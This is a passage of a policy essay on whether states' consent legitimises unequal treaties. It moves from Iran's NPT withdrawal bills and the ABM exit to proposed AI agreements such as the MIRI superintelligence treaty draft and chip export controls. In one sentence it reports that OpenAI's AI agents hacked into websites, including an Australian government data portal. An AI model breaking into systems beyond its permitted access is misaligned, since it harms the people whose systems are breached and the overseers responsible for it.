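The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026 and struck Natanz once more. In late March, a group of Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT, repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal, and seek nuclear cooperation with friendly countries. According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, the spokesman of parliament's national security committee called membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. He added that Iran still did not intend to build nuclear weapons. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) noted that parliament had not met since the war began.

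Lawmakers submitted another bill in September, after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the Board voted 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, and that the bill needed the Speaker's approval before it could be debated. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described the debate, still ongoing in mid-November, as intense.

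On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would pass an urgent withdrawal bill as soon as the country's leadership decided to leave. He stressed that members of parliament could not make that decision themselves, according to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran remained in the treaty, with the withdrawal bills already drafted.

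Iran would have little trouble meeting the terms of Article X, because attacks on nuclear plants under IAEA inspection are clearly extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. Iran also has less to lose by withdrawing because it is already under heavy sanctions, although it could lose some of the Russian and Chinese support it had on the IAEA Board.

The main obstacle to withdrawal is the threat of force. Iran's enemies would probably take withdrawal as a decision to build a bomb, whatever its officials said, and President Trump was threatening new attacks in November. Iran has suffered attacks as a member too, so the lawmakers can reasonably say that membership protects it less than it should. But withdrawal would give the United States a better excuse for the next attack and end the routine inspections that could support Iran's denials.

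The repeated bills look at least partly like an attempt to gain a voice. They show other governments what they would lose if Iran left, without committing the leadership to leaving. A country that stays because it might be bombed if it left has not renewed its agreement to the treaty's terms.

### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty's withdrawal clause used almost the same words as Article X and required six months' notice. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Nobody imposed sanctions, and the United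 States was soon building the missile defences the treaty had prohibited.

This exit passed all four tests. Putin did present new Russian missiles, designed to get past such defences, as a response to it, but that setback came years afterwards and the United States could bear it.

The spokesman of the Iranian committee asked why the West should object to Iran leaving one treaty when the United States had left more than 60 international organisations and conventions. The comparison is partly unfair, since leaving a cultural organisation does not bring anyone closer to a nuclear bomb. The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better comparison. The treaty's supporters had feared for decades that unlimited missile defences would lead to larger nuclear arsenals, so the mild reaction in 2001 is hard to explain on the grounds that the exit was harmless. Other states had no practical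 way to penalise the United States.

Strong states can also suffer consequences for leaving treaties. Helfer argues that a state that repeatedly leaves or refuses to join treaties loses some of its reputation for cooperation. But the prospect of a damaged reputation deters a state much less than the prospect of an air raid. Two states can therefore have the same legal right to leave a treaty even though one is much freer to use it.

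### What staying shows

If Ireland could leave the NPT tomorrow without any bad consequences and chose to stay, that would show that it preferred the whole treaty to being outside it. But Ireland might still not accept the five states' privileges, because it has no way to keep the ban and reject them.

Leaving the treaty would not free Ireland from those privileges either. In a study Helfer discusses, John Orbell and colleagues define a person who exits a group as someone who moves out of reach of the effects its members have on others. A state can leave a customs union in roughly that sense, but no country can move out of reach of a nuclear war. If Ireland left, the five would still have their weapons, and Ireland would have one less place to object to them.

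Orbell and colleagues also ran an experiment that counts against treating staying as consent. Their subjects played a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the others, and could also leave for a fixed payment. The researchers expected the cooperators to leave more often, since they earned less, but more of those who took advantage left. The researchers concluded that many cooperators stayed because they cared about the group. A government may likewise stay in a bad bargain because its departure would hurt others, though the experiment studied individuals, not states.

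In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party. More than seventy states have joined, including Ireland, Mexico and South Africa. Joining took a new and deliberate decision, so it is much better evidence that these states are willing to renounce nuclear weapons than their decades of not leaving the NPT. But they renounced the weapons on equal terms, so joining is not evidence that they accept the NPT's exemption for nuclear-weapon states.

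### Why a treaty cannot simply make leaving easy

Premise 5 would be stronger if states could leave the NPT without penalty, but the treaty would do less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If two rivals could each build a bomb within a year and leave whenever they liked, neither could rely on the other's promise for much longer than the notice period. Each would have reason to keep engineers and material ready, which would frighten the other. If leaving brought heavy penalties, they could trust each other more, but neither state's continued membership would be good evidence that it still agreed to the treaty.

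Helfer describes a similar problem for negotiators, who can persuade more states to join with a generous withdrawal clause but keep them in with a strict one. If a clause is too strict, states may refuse to join, or violate the treaty when circumstances change. The problem is less severe for trade agreements, because members can deny a departing state the benefits. But a state that leaves an arms treaty may still benefit from its neighbours' restraint while it builds its own weapons.

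Some states probably knew all this when they joined and accepted the consequences of leaving along with the other terms. A defender could point to that acceptance, but it was part of their original consent, so staying adds nothing to it. If a state joined under pressure, or its government had no right to speak for its people, later years of membership cannot repair that defect.

Better rules could reduce the conflict but not remove it. Under the American model investment treaty of 2004, investments made before a country withdraws stay protected for another ten years. The NPT could similarly require a state that left to keep under inspection any plants and material it had acquired as a member. The state could still leave, but it would not be allowed to build a bomb with what it had received for peaceful purposes. Another proposal that Helfer reports would make a departing state explain itself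 to a special conference of the parties. That would at least give the state a hearing. But non-nuclear states have resisted tighter withdrawal rules, which is understandable when the five nuclear-weapon states offer nothing in return.

When a treaty has a fixed term, states can reconsider it together at renewal, so no state has to face the penalties for leaving on its own. The NPT had a fixed term until 1995, but a majority could renew it for everyone, and the powerful states could concentrate their pressure on one conference. A better rule would keep the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons permanent, but let the privileges of the five recognized nuclear states, such as their exemption from inspections, lapse unless the parties agreed to renew them. That would give the five a reason to bargain without giving anyone a right to build a bomb. The other states' agreement to renew the privileges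 would then be meaningful, because they could refuse without ending the ban.

Compensation could help states that cannot get back what they gave up. Helfer discusses work by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach on agreements in which one state pays another to stop a harmful activity. The payer fears that the recipient will take the money and leave, and the recipient fears that the payments will stop. Ukraine had to take an irreversible step by sending away its warheads, while Russia could break its promise at any time.

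Paying every state that left would reward withdrawal and might help finance new arsenals. A narrower rule would compensate a state, with money or conventional defences, only if it had disarmed in reliance on a promise that another party then broke. The state could claim this compensation without leaving the treaty. An independent panel would have to decide such claims, because Russia could veto one in the Security Council. Under this rule, Ukraine could have claimed compensation in 2014, when it lost Crimea, eight years before the full invasion.

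## Proposed AI agreements and the states that would be asked to join

No binding treaty on AI divides its parties into classes as the NPT does, and the two leading AI powers are not negotiating one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to begin a dialogue on AI. The channel was still not working shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to VOA (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed at the meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits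 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Other governments want to go further. Britain hopes to broker a global agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and several EU ministers called for one on 1 December 2026, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Researchers and campaigners have already drafted terms. Smaller states will have the most influence over the terms before they sign, so the proposals are worth testing now.

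### Equal limits and unequal control

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task, until people know how to build it safely. MIRI published a shorter account, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

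The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. It counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is prohibited.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP is unrestricted.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

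DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the main limit is well below what companies were already using. Each party would have 120 days to move into monitored facilities any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would also have to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

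All these limits would also apply to the United States and China. Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states kept the weapons that the other parties renounced, but under these limits the leading powers would give up the most. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. Senegal would lose less, because nobody there is planning the training runs it would give up.

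The limits still favour the leaders in one way. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the treaty, including those above the new limit, but a latecomer could not train an equivalent. Under Article XIII, parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Anyone can download some strong models for free, so this gap is smaller than the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

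The main inequality in the draft is one of control. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, but the Council would appoint its head, and either member could veto its decisions. The Council itself could act only by consensus. The two countries would have these powers over the other parties:

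- *Amendments.* An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them.
- *Training.* American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in writing and on site. The article names the two countries and not the Council, so a state that joined the Council later would not gain this right automatically.
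- *Inspections.* A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, and China one of a Chinese site.
- *Information.* The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns.

The power over amendments in the MIRI draft goes much further than anything in the NPT, whose five nuclear-weapon states can only block amendments. Under the draft, two governments could change the duties of all the others. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the draft article requires only the Council's agreement. They also model the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is far larger and mostly elected.

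If Kenya joined this treaty, it would accept both the rules in the text and any rules the United States and China later agreed on, and it would permanently give up its say over those later rules. This would also weaken the Kenyan government's authority to consent on its people's behalf, because parliament cannot debate rules that nobody has written yet.

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement. No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and the treaty can adapt faster if fewer states have to approve a change. Council members would also pay for the regular budget. The Council could admit other states, depending on their bargaining power, but in its summary MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two founders.

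### Joining and leaving under Article XII

Article XII of the draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. Parties would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb AI facilities. They would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop, and they could not annex territory or try to change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

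These actions could also target states that had never joined the treaty. Article II counts any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country could become a target because one of its companies trained a language model as large as DeepSeek-R1. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so it could presumably condemn an American strike only if the United States agreed.

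A treaty cannot authorise force against a state that has not joined it, so the UN Charter would determine whether such a strike was lawful. Scher and colleagues rely on the Charter's right of self-defence, and they think self-defence may require acting first because the danger could develop so quickly. Most international lawyers accept self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, which would not cover a strike on a half-built data centre. Most threats to bomb one would therefore be unlawful unless the Security Council had authorised the attack.

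Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would not void Senegal's consent, since Senegal has no AI programme to attack. The case is harder for a state with a large programme. Under the draft, it could avoid an attack by stopping the programme, without joining the treaty. If it stopped and later joined to get chips, its consent would probably be valid. If the treaty's sponsors told it that only joining would prevent an attack, and the attack would have been unlawful, its consent would be void.

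In practice these two cases could be hard to tell apart. A government that shuts down its programme has to convince the coalition that it has done so, and the obvious way would be to join the treaty and admit inspectors. An official might then say that nobody had demanded accession, even though the government saw no other way to be safe.

For most states, the pressure to join would be economic. Article I denies non-parties any chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, "even if some are reluctant". If the benefits did not persuade a state, the coalition could impose sanctions. The two largest suppliers would have go-it-alone power, because they would end the open market in AI chips whether or not smaller states agreed.

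The coalition can defend part of this pressure. If unmonitored chips endanger everyone, refusing to sell them is like refusing to supply customers who ignore safety rules. Sanctions on a state that has no dangerous programme and simply objects to the two-member Council are harder to defend, and might well count as coercion by Alan Wertheimer's tests. By Serena Olsaretti's standard, even a justified refusal to sell chips could make a state's consent involuntary if the state joined because its hospitals could not run without the chips.

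Leaving would be even harder. Article XV copies the NPT's clause on extraordinary events but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must destroy its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or send them to a place abroad that the Council approves. Chips are South Korea's largest export, so leaving would mean dismantling one of its main industries. A state that left would still be subject to Article XII.

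Withdrawal would therefore be lawful but would fail the other tests of a real choice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. Their reason is that a state that could leave with its chips might start a race to superintelligence. But staying on these terms would hardly show that a state still consented to the agreement.

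### Middle powers that press others to join

Another proposed agreement would start with middle powers and would not rely on American or Chinese leadership. Its supporters think middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor persuade the superpowers to stop one, so many might ally with a superpower and hope it respects their independence once it has won. To avoid this, middle powers would form a binding coalition and press everyone else, including the superpowers, to accept monitoring of the kind in the MIRI draft.

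The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If that failed, it would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally economic isolation. Its members could have considerable power over the supply of chips. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia is American, but TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch. However, Taiwan relies on American protection, so the United States could press it to stay out of the coalition.

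If the United States joined because of these restrictions, its consent would still be fairly free, since it has a huge economy and could eventually develop its own supplies. A poor country would have fewer alternatives. An embargo meant for the superpowers might do the most harm to states that could never build superintelligence. The coalition could avoid this by penalising dangerous training instead of non-membership. It could then put strong pressure on the United States and China while leaving Laos free to stay out.

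Middle powers might also improve their alternatives by building AI together. A memo summarised by Uppsala University (2026) describes them as having to either depend on foreign AI or limit its use and risk falling behind, and recommends that they pool computers, energy, researchers and data. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that such a group could probably build leading models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would need much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many the group could recruit, because many of those researchers have moved to American companies and may not return.

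Recent events have made dependence look riskier. In June 2026 the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* protested against a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from two of the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. The forum represents an industry that wants European investment, but its concern is reasonable. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compared computing capacity to the reserves Finland keeps for emergencies, and said that a country that cannot meet its essential needs risks "having its choices narrowed by somebody else".

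A joint project would give middle powers something to bargain with, as Sweden's nuclear expertise did in the 1960s. But the project's models would need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI draft would prohibit them. If a group of states gave up a project it could have built in return for seats on the Council, its consent would mean much more than the consent of states with nothing to give up.

### Declarations by the willing

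Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, which the United States and several partners founded in December 2025. In November 2026 the United States signed its San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, they agreed to protect ports, energy and computer networks, to act together against economic coercion, and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

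These countries probably agreed freely, although some rely on the United States for defence or chips. The declaration is not a treaty, and its main effect may be on countries that did not sign it. If the members coordinate their rules on sensitive technology, a buyer in Malaysia or Kenya will have fewer alternatives when one supplier refuses. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could exploit them. Stronger coordination could reduce such dependence for members while increasing it for everyone else. China's foreign ministry criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" after the signing, although China also restricts exports of materials that chipmakers need.

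A September call for international oversight had broader support from smaller states. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), backed by presidents and prime ministers, proposes that developers test their most advanced models before release and let independent experts examine them. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities.

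Finland and Norway led the call for control of frontier AI models. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists eighteen other countries and the president of the European Commission as supporters. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and creates no institution. The call also leaves the capability thresholds to later negotiations.

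Ireland, one of the supporters, also led the early campaign for what became the NPT, but the superpowers wrote most of the text. The same could happen with AI. The twenty or so governments have freely agreed that the world should have rules for AI, but their agreement would not show that they accepted a Council of two if the United States and China later proposed one.

France co-hosted another attempt in November, which brought in some of the missing states. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

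### Access in return for restraint

The proposals so far offer poorer countries little. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI initiatives. Stauffacher argues that most states will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

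Stauffacher's binding rules would cover only extreme risks, such as losing control of an AI system or using one to make biological weapons. They would apply to systems that took 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and were much more capable than earlier ones. This threshold is a hundred to a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's limit. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would otherwise make their own rules. Stauffacher compares this to banking after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose collapse could endanger the whole system but kept control over the rest.

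Countries that accepted the rules would get shared regional computing centres, open models that anyone could use, and help adapting existing AI models to their own languages and needs. Stauffacher bases this bargain on Article IV of the NPT. He also treats that article as a warning, because many countries think they never really received the nuclear technology it promised, so he wants the access to be "real, funded, and early".

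Timing matters a great deal for consent. A country that accepts limits now in return for computers in ten years depends on the richer states to keep their word, as the non-nuclear states did over disarmament. If the computing centre opens first, the country can see what it is getting. The richer states then have reason to worry that a country will take the computers and leave the agreement, but with a threshold this high, few recipients could do anything dangerous with them.

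The rules would be equal in form because they depend on what a system can do, not on who built it. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold, which would protect small states better than review by a Council of two superpowers. That protection would depend largely on who appointed the panel and whether governments could overrule it.

Offering access can also put pressure on a state. In June 2026, according to Stauffacher, attacks on data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A country exposed to such disruption might sign almost anything to get its own computing centre. If the rich states owed it no such help, the proposal is still an offer, but the country's signature would be better evidence that it needed the computers than that it thought the rules were fair. This may not matter much for Stauffacher's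 rules, which seem mild, but the same offer attached to the MIRI draft would deserve more suspicion.

### The American chip tiers of 2025

The United States has already tried to control access to AI without asking for other countries' consent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. American companies could sell advanced AI chips with few restrictions to eighteen close allies, but hardly at all to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where the rule capped how much computing power each country could buy.

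Poland and Switzerland were in the middle tier, although Poland is a NATO ally. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. One of its objections was that treating dozens of countries as second-tier would damage U.S. relations with them.

Poland had no say in either decision. It probably had no right to buy American chips, so the rule may not have wronged it, but the United States could raise or lower its access at will. Since Poland had never agreed to the rule, though, nobody could dismiss its complaints by saying that it had.

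Five of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States had been in the middle tier: India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States now had to ask for their agreement, which gave them a chance to bargain. But it still sets its own export rules, so signing does not protect them from another change of policy.

The table applies the five premises of the argument from consent to each arrangement.

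| Arrangement | 1. Free agreement | 2. Authority to agree | 3. Terms that consent would have to justify | 4. Power over weaker states | 5. Staying as renewed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Doubtful for states that need chips or fear an attack | Weak for later amendments, which no parliament could review first | Equal limits, but control by two states | Great, because two states can change everyone's duties | Almost worthless, because leaving means giving up chips |
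| Middle-power coalition | Free for founders, doubtful for poor states under embargo | Depends on each government | Heavy costs for outsiders | Mostly over outsiders | Weak if leaving brings an embargo |
| Pax Silica | Probably free | Doubtful for Qatar and the UAE | Few firm duties, under American leadership | The US keeps control of its own exports | Some value, unless members fear losing technology |
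| Call for control | Free | Doubtful for Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE | None yet | None yet | Nothing binding to leave |
| Access for restraint | Free if essential access does not depend on signing | Depends on each government | Mostly equal rules | Depends on who controls the threshold and the money | Depends on exit terms that nobody has written |
| Chip tiers of 2025 | Nobody asked | Nobody asked | Unequal access, without consent to justify it | Great, because the US could change the tiers alone | Nothing to leave |

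The arrangements that states signed most freely require the least of them. The MIRI draft requires much more, and states' consent to it would be the least free of any proposed agreement, so its defenders need to justify its terms on grounds other than consent.

### The shared danger

Proponents' main reason for asking small states to join is that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill people there too. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, a ban protects people only if it covers every state.

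Small states also have little control over the danger now. The Straits Times reported that in 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australians had not agreed to bear that risk. A treaty that stopped American and Chinese companies from building more dangerous systems would give Australia protection that it cannot get alone. The MIRI draft would restrain the strongest states most, which makes it better than the NPT in an important way.

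The strength of this argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and other researchers think the danger is much smaller. If the chance is one in ten, a state that refused any limits would be treating its neighbours very badly, but if it is one in a million, poor countries could lose more in medicine and economic growth from a decades-long ban than they gained in safety.

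As with the NPT, even a high risk would justify only the powers that help to reduce it. The limits on training would clearly help if the MIRI draft is right about how superintelligence might arise. Having American and Chinese inspectors in each other's facilities would also help, because neither government would trust the other's assurances. But each country's right to block inspections of its own sites makes nobody safer, since the United States and China are the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

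Scher and colleagues' argument about speed is also weaker than it looks, because their draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. That would give a larger group of states time to vote on whether to keep the change.

### Making consent count for more

The best change to the MIRI draft would be to remove two states' power to amend it. Temporary emergency limits could still apply immediately. A lasting change to a technical limit could require the votes of two-thirds of the parties, including the United States and China, and then bind all parties. A new kind of duty, or a change in how the treaty is governed, could bind only the states that ratified it. States would then know roughly what they were agreeing to.

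The other parties could also elect some members of the Council, as they do for most seats on the IAEA's Board. No member should be able to vote on an inspection of its own sites or a finding about its own use of force. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on it, though the great powers have often avoided applying this rule.

A state should also be able to refuse membership without losing everything that depends on AI. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections although it is no longer a party to the NPT, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it could likewise accept inspections of its chips without signing the AI treaty. The coalition could offer the same terms to every state. A state that let inspectors in and respected the limits could then keep its chips without accepting the Council's authority. If it joined anyway, that would be good evidence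 that it wanted to be a member.

For the same reason, the coalition should not use force or sanctions against a state just for staying out, but it could still act against dangerous training anywhere. That would keep the reason for the ban, which applies to India whether or not it signs, separate from the claim that India agreed to the Council's powers.

An agreement could give every country enough computing power and AI services for hospitals, schools and other basic needs, whether or not it joined. Members would get additional help that was useful but not essential. Richer states might object to paying for countries that refused to sign, but they would benefit too, because a signature given for the additional help would be much harder to dismiss than one given to keep hospitals open.

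Withdrawal could be made fairer to the departing state without becoming dangerous. The state might still have to give up its largest chip clusters, but it could be paid their full value, and a neutral country could hold the clusters in case the state rejoined. The Council's special powers could also expire after ten years unless most of the other parties renewed them, while the limits on training stayed in force.

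The United States and China might reject all this. MIRI describes a path to adoption in which they would negotiate limits with each other first, and other countries would join afterwards. Smaller states would then face a finished text, as the non-nuclear states nearly did in 1967. But the two powers would need some of those states from the beginning, because they could not track the world's chips without the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Netherlands, which also supported the September call for oversight, could make its help in monitoring chip-making machines conditional on elected seats for countries with nothing comparable to offer.
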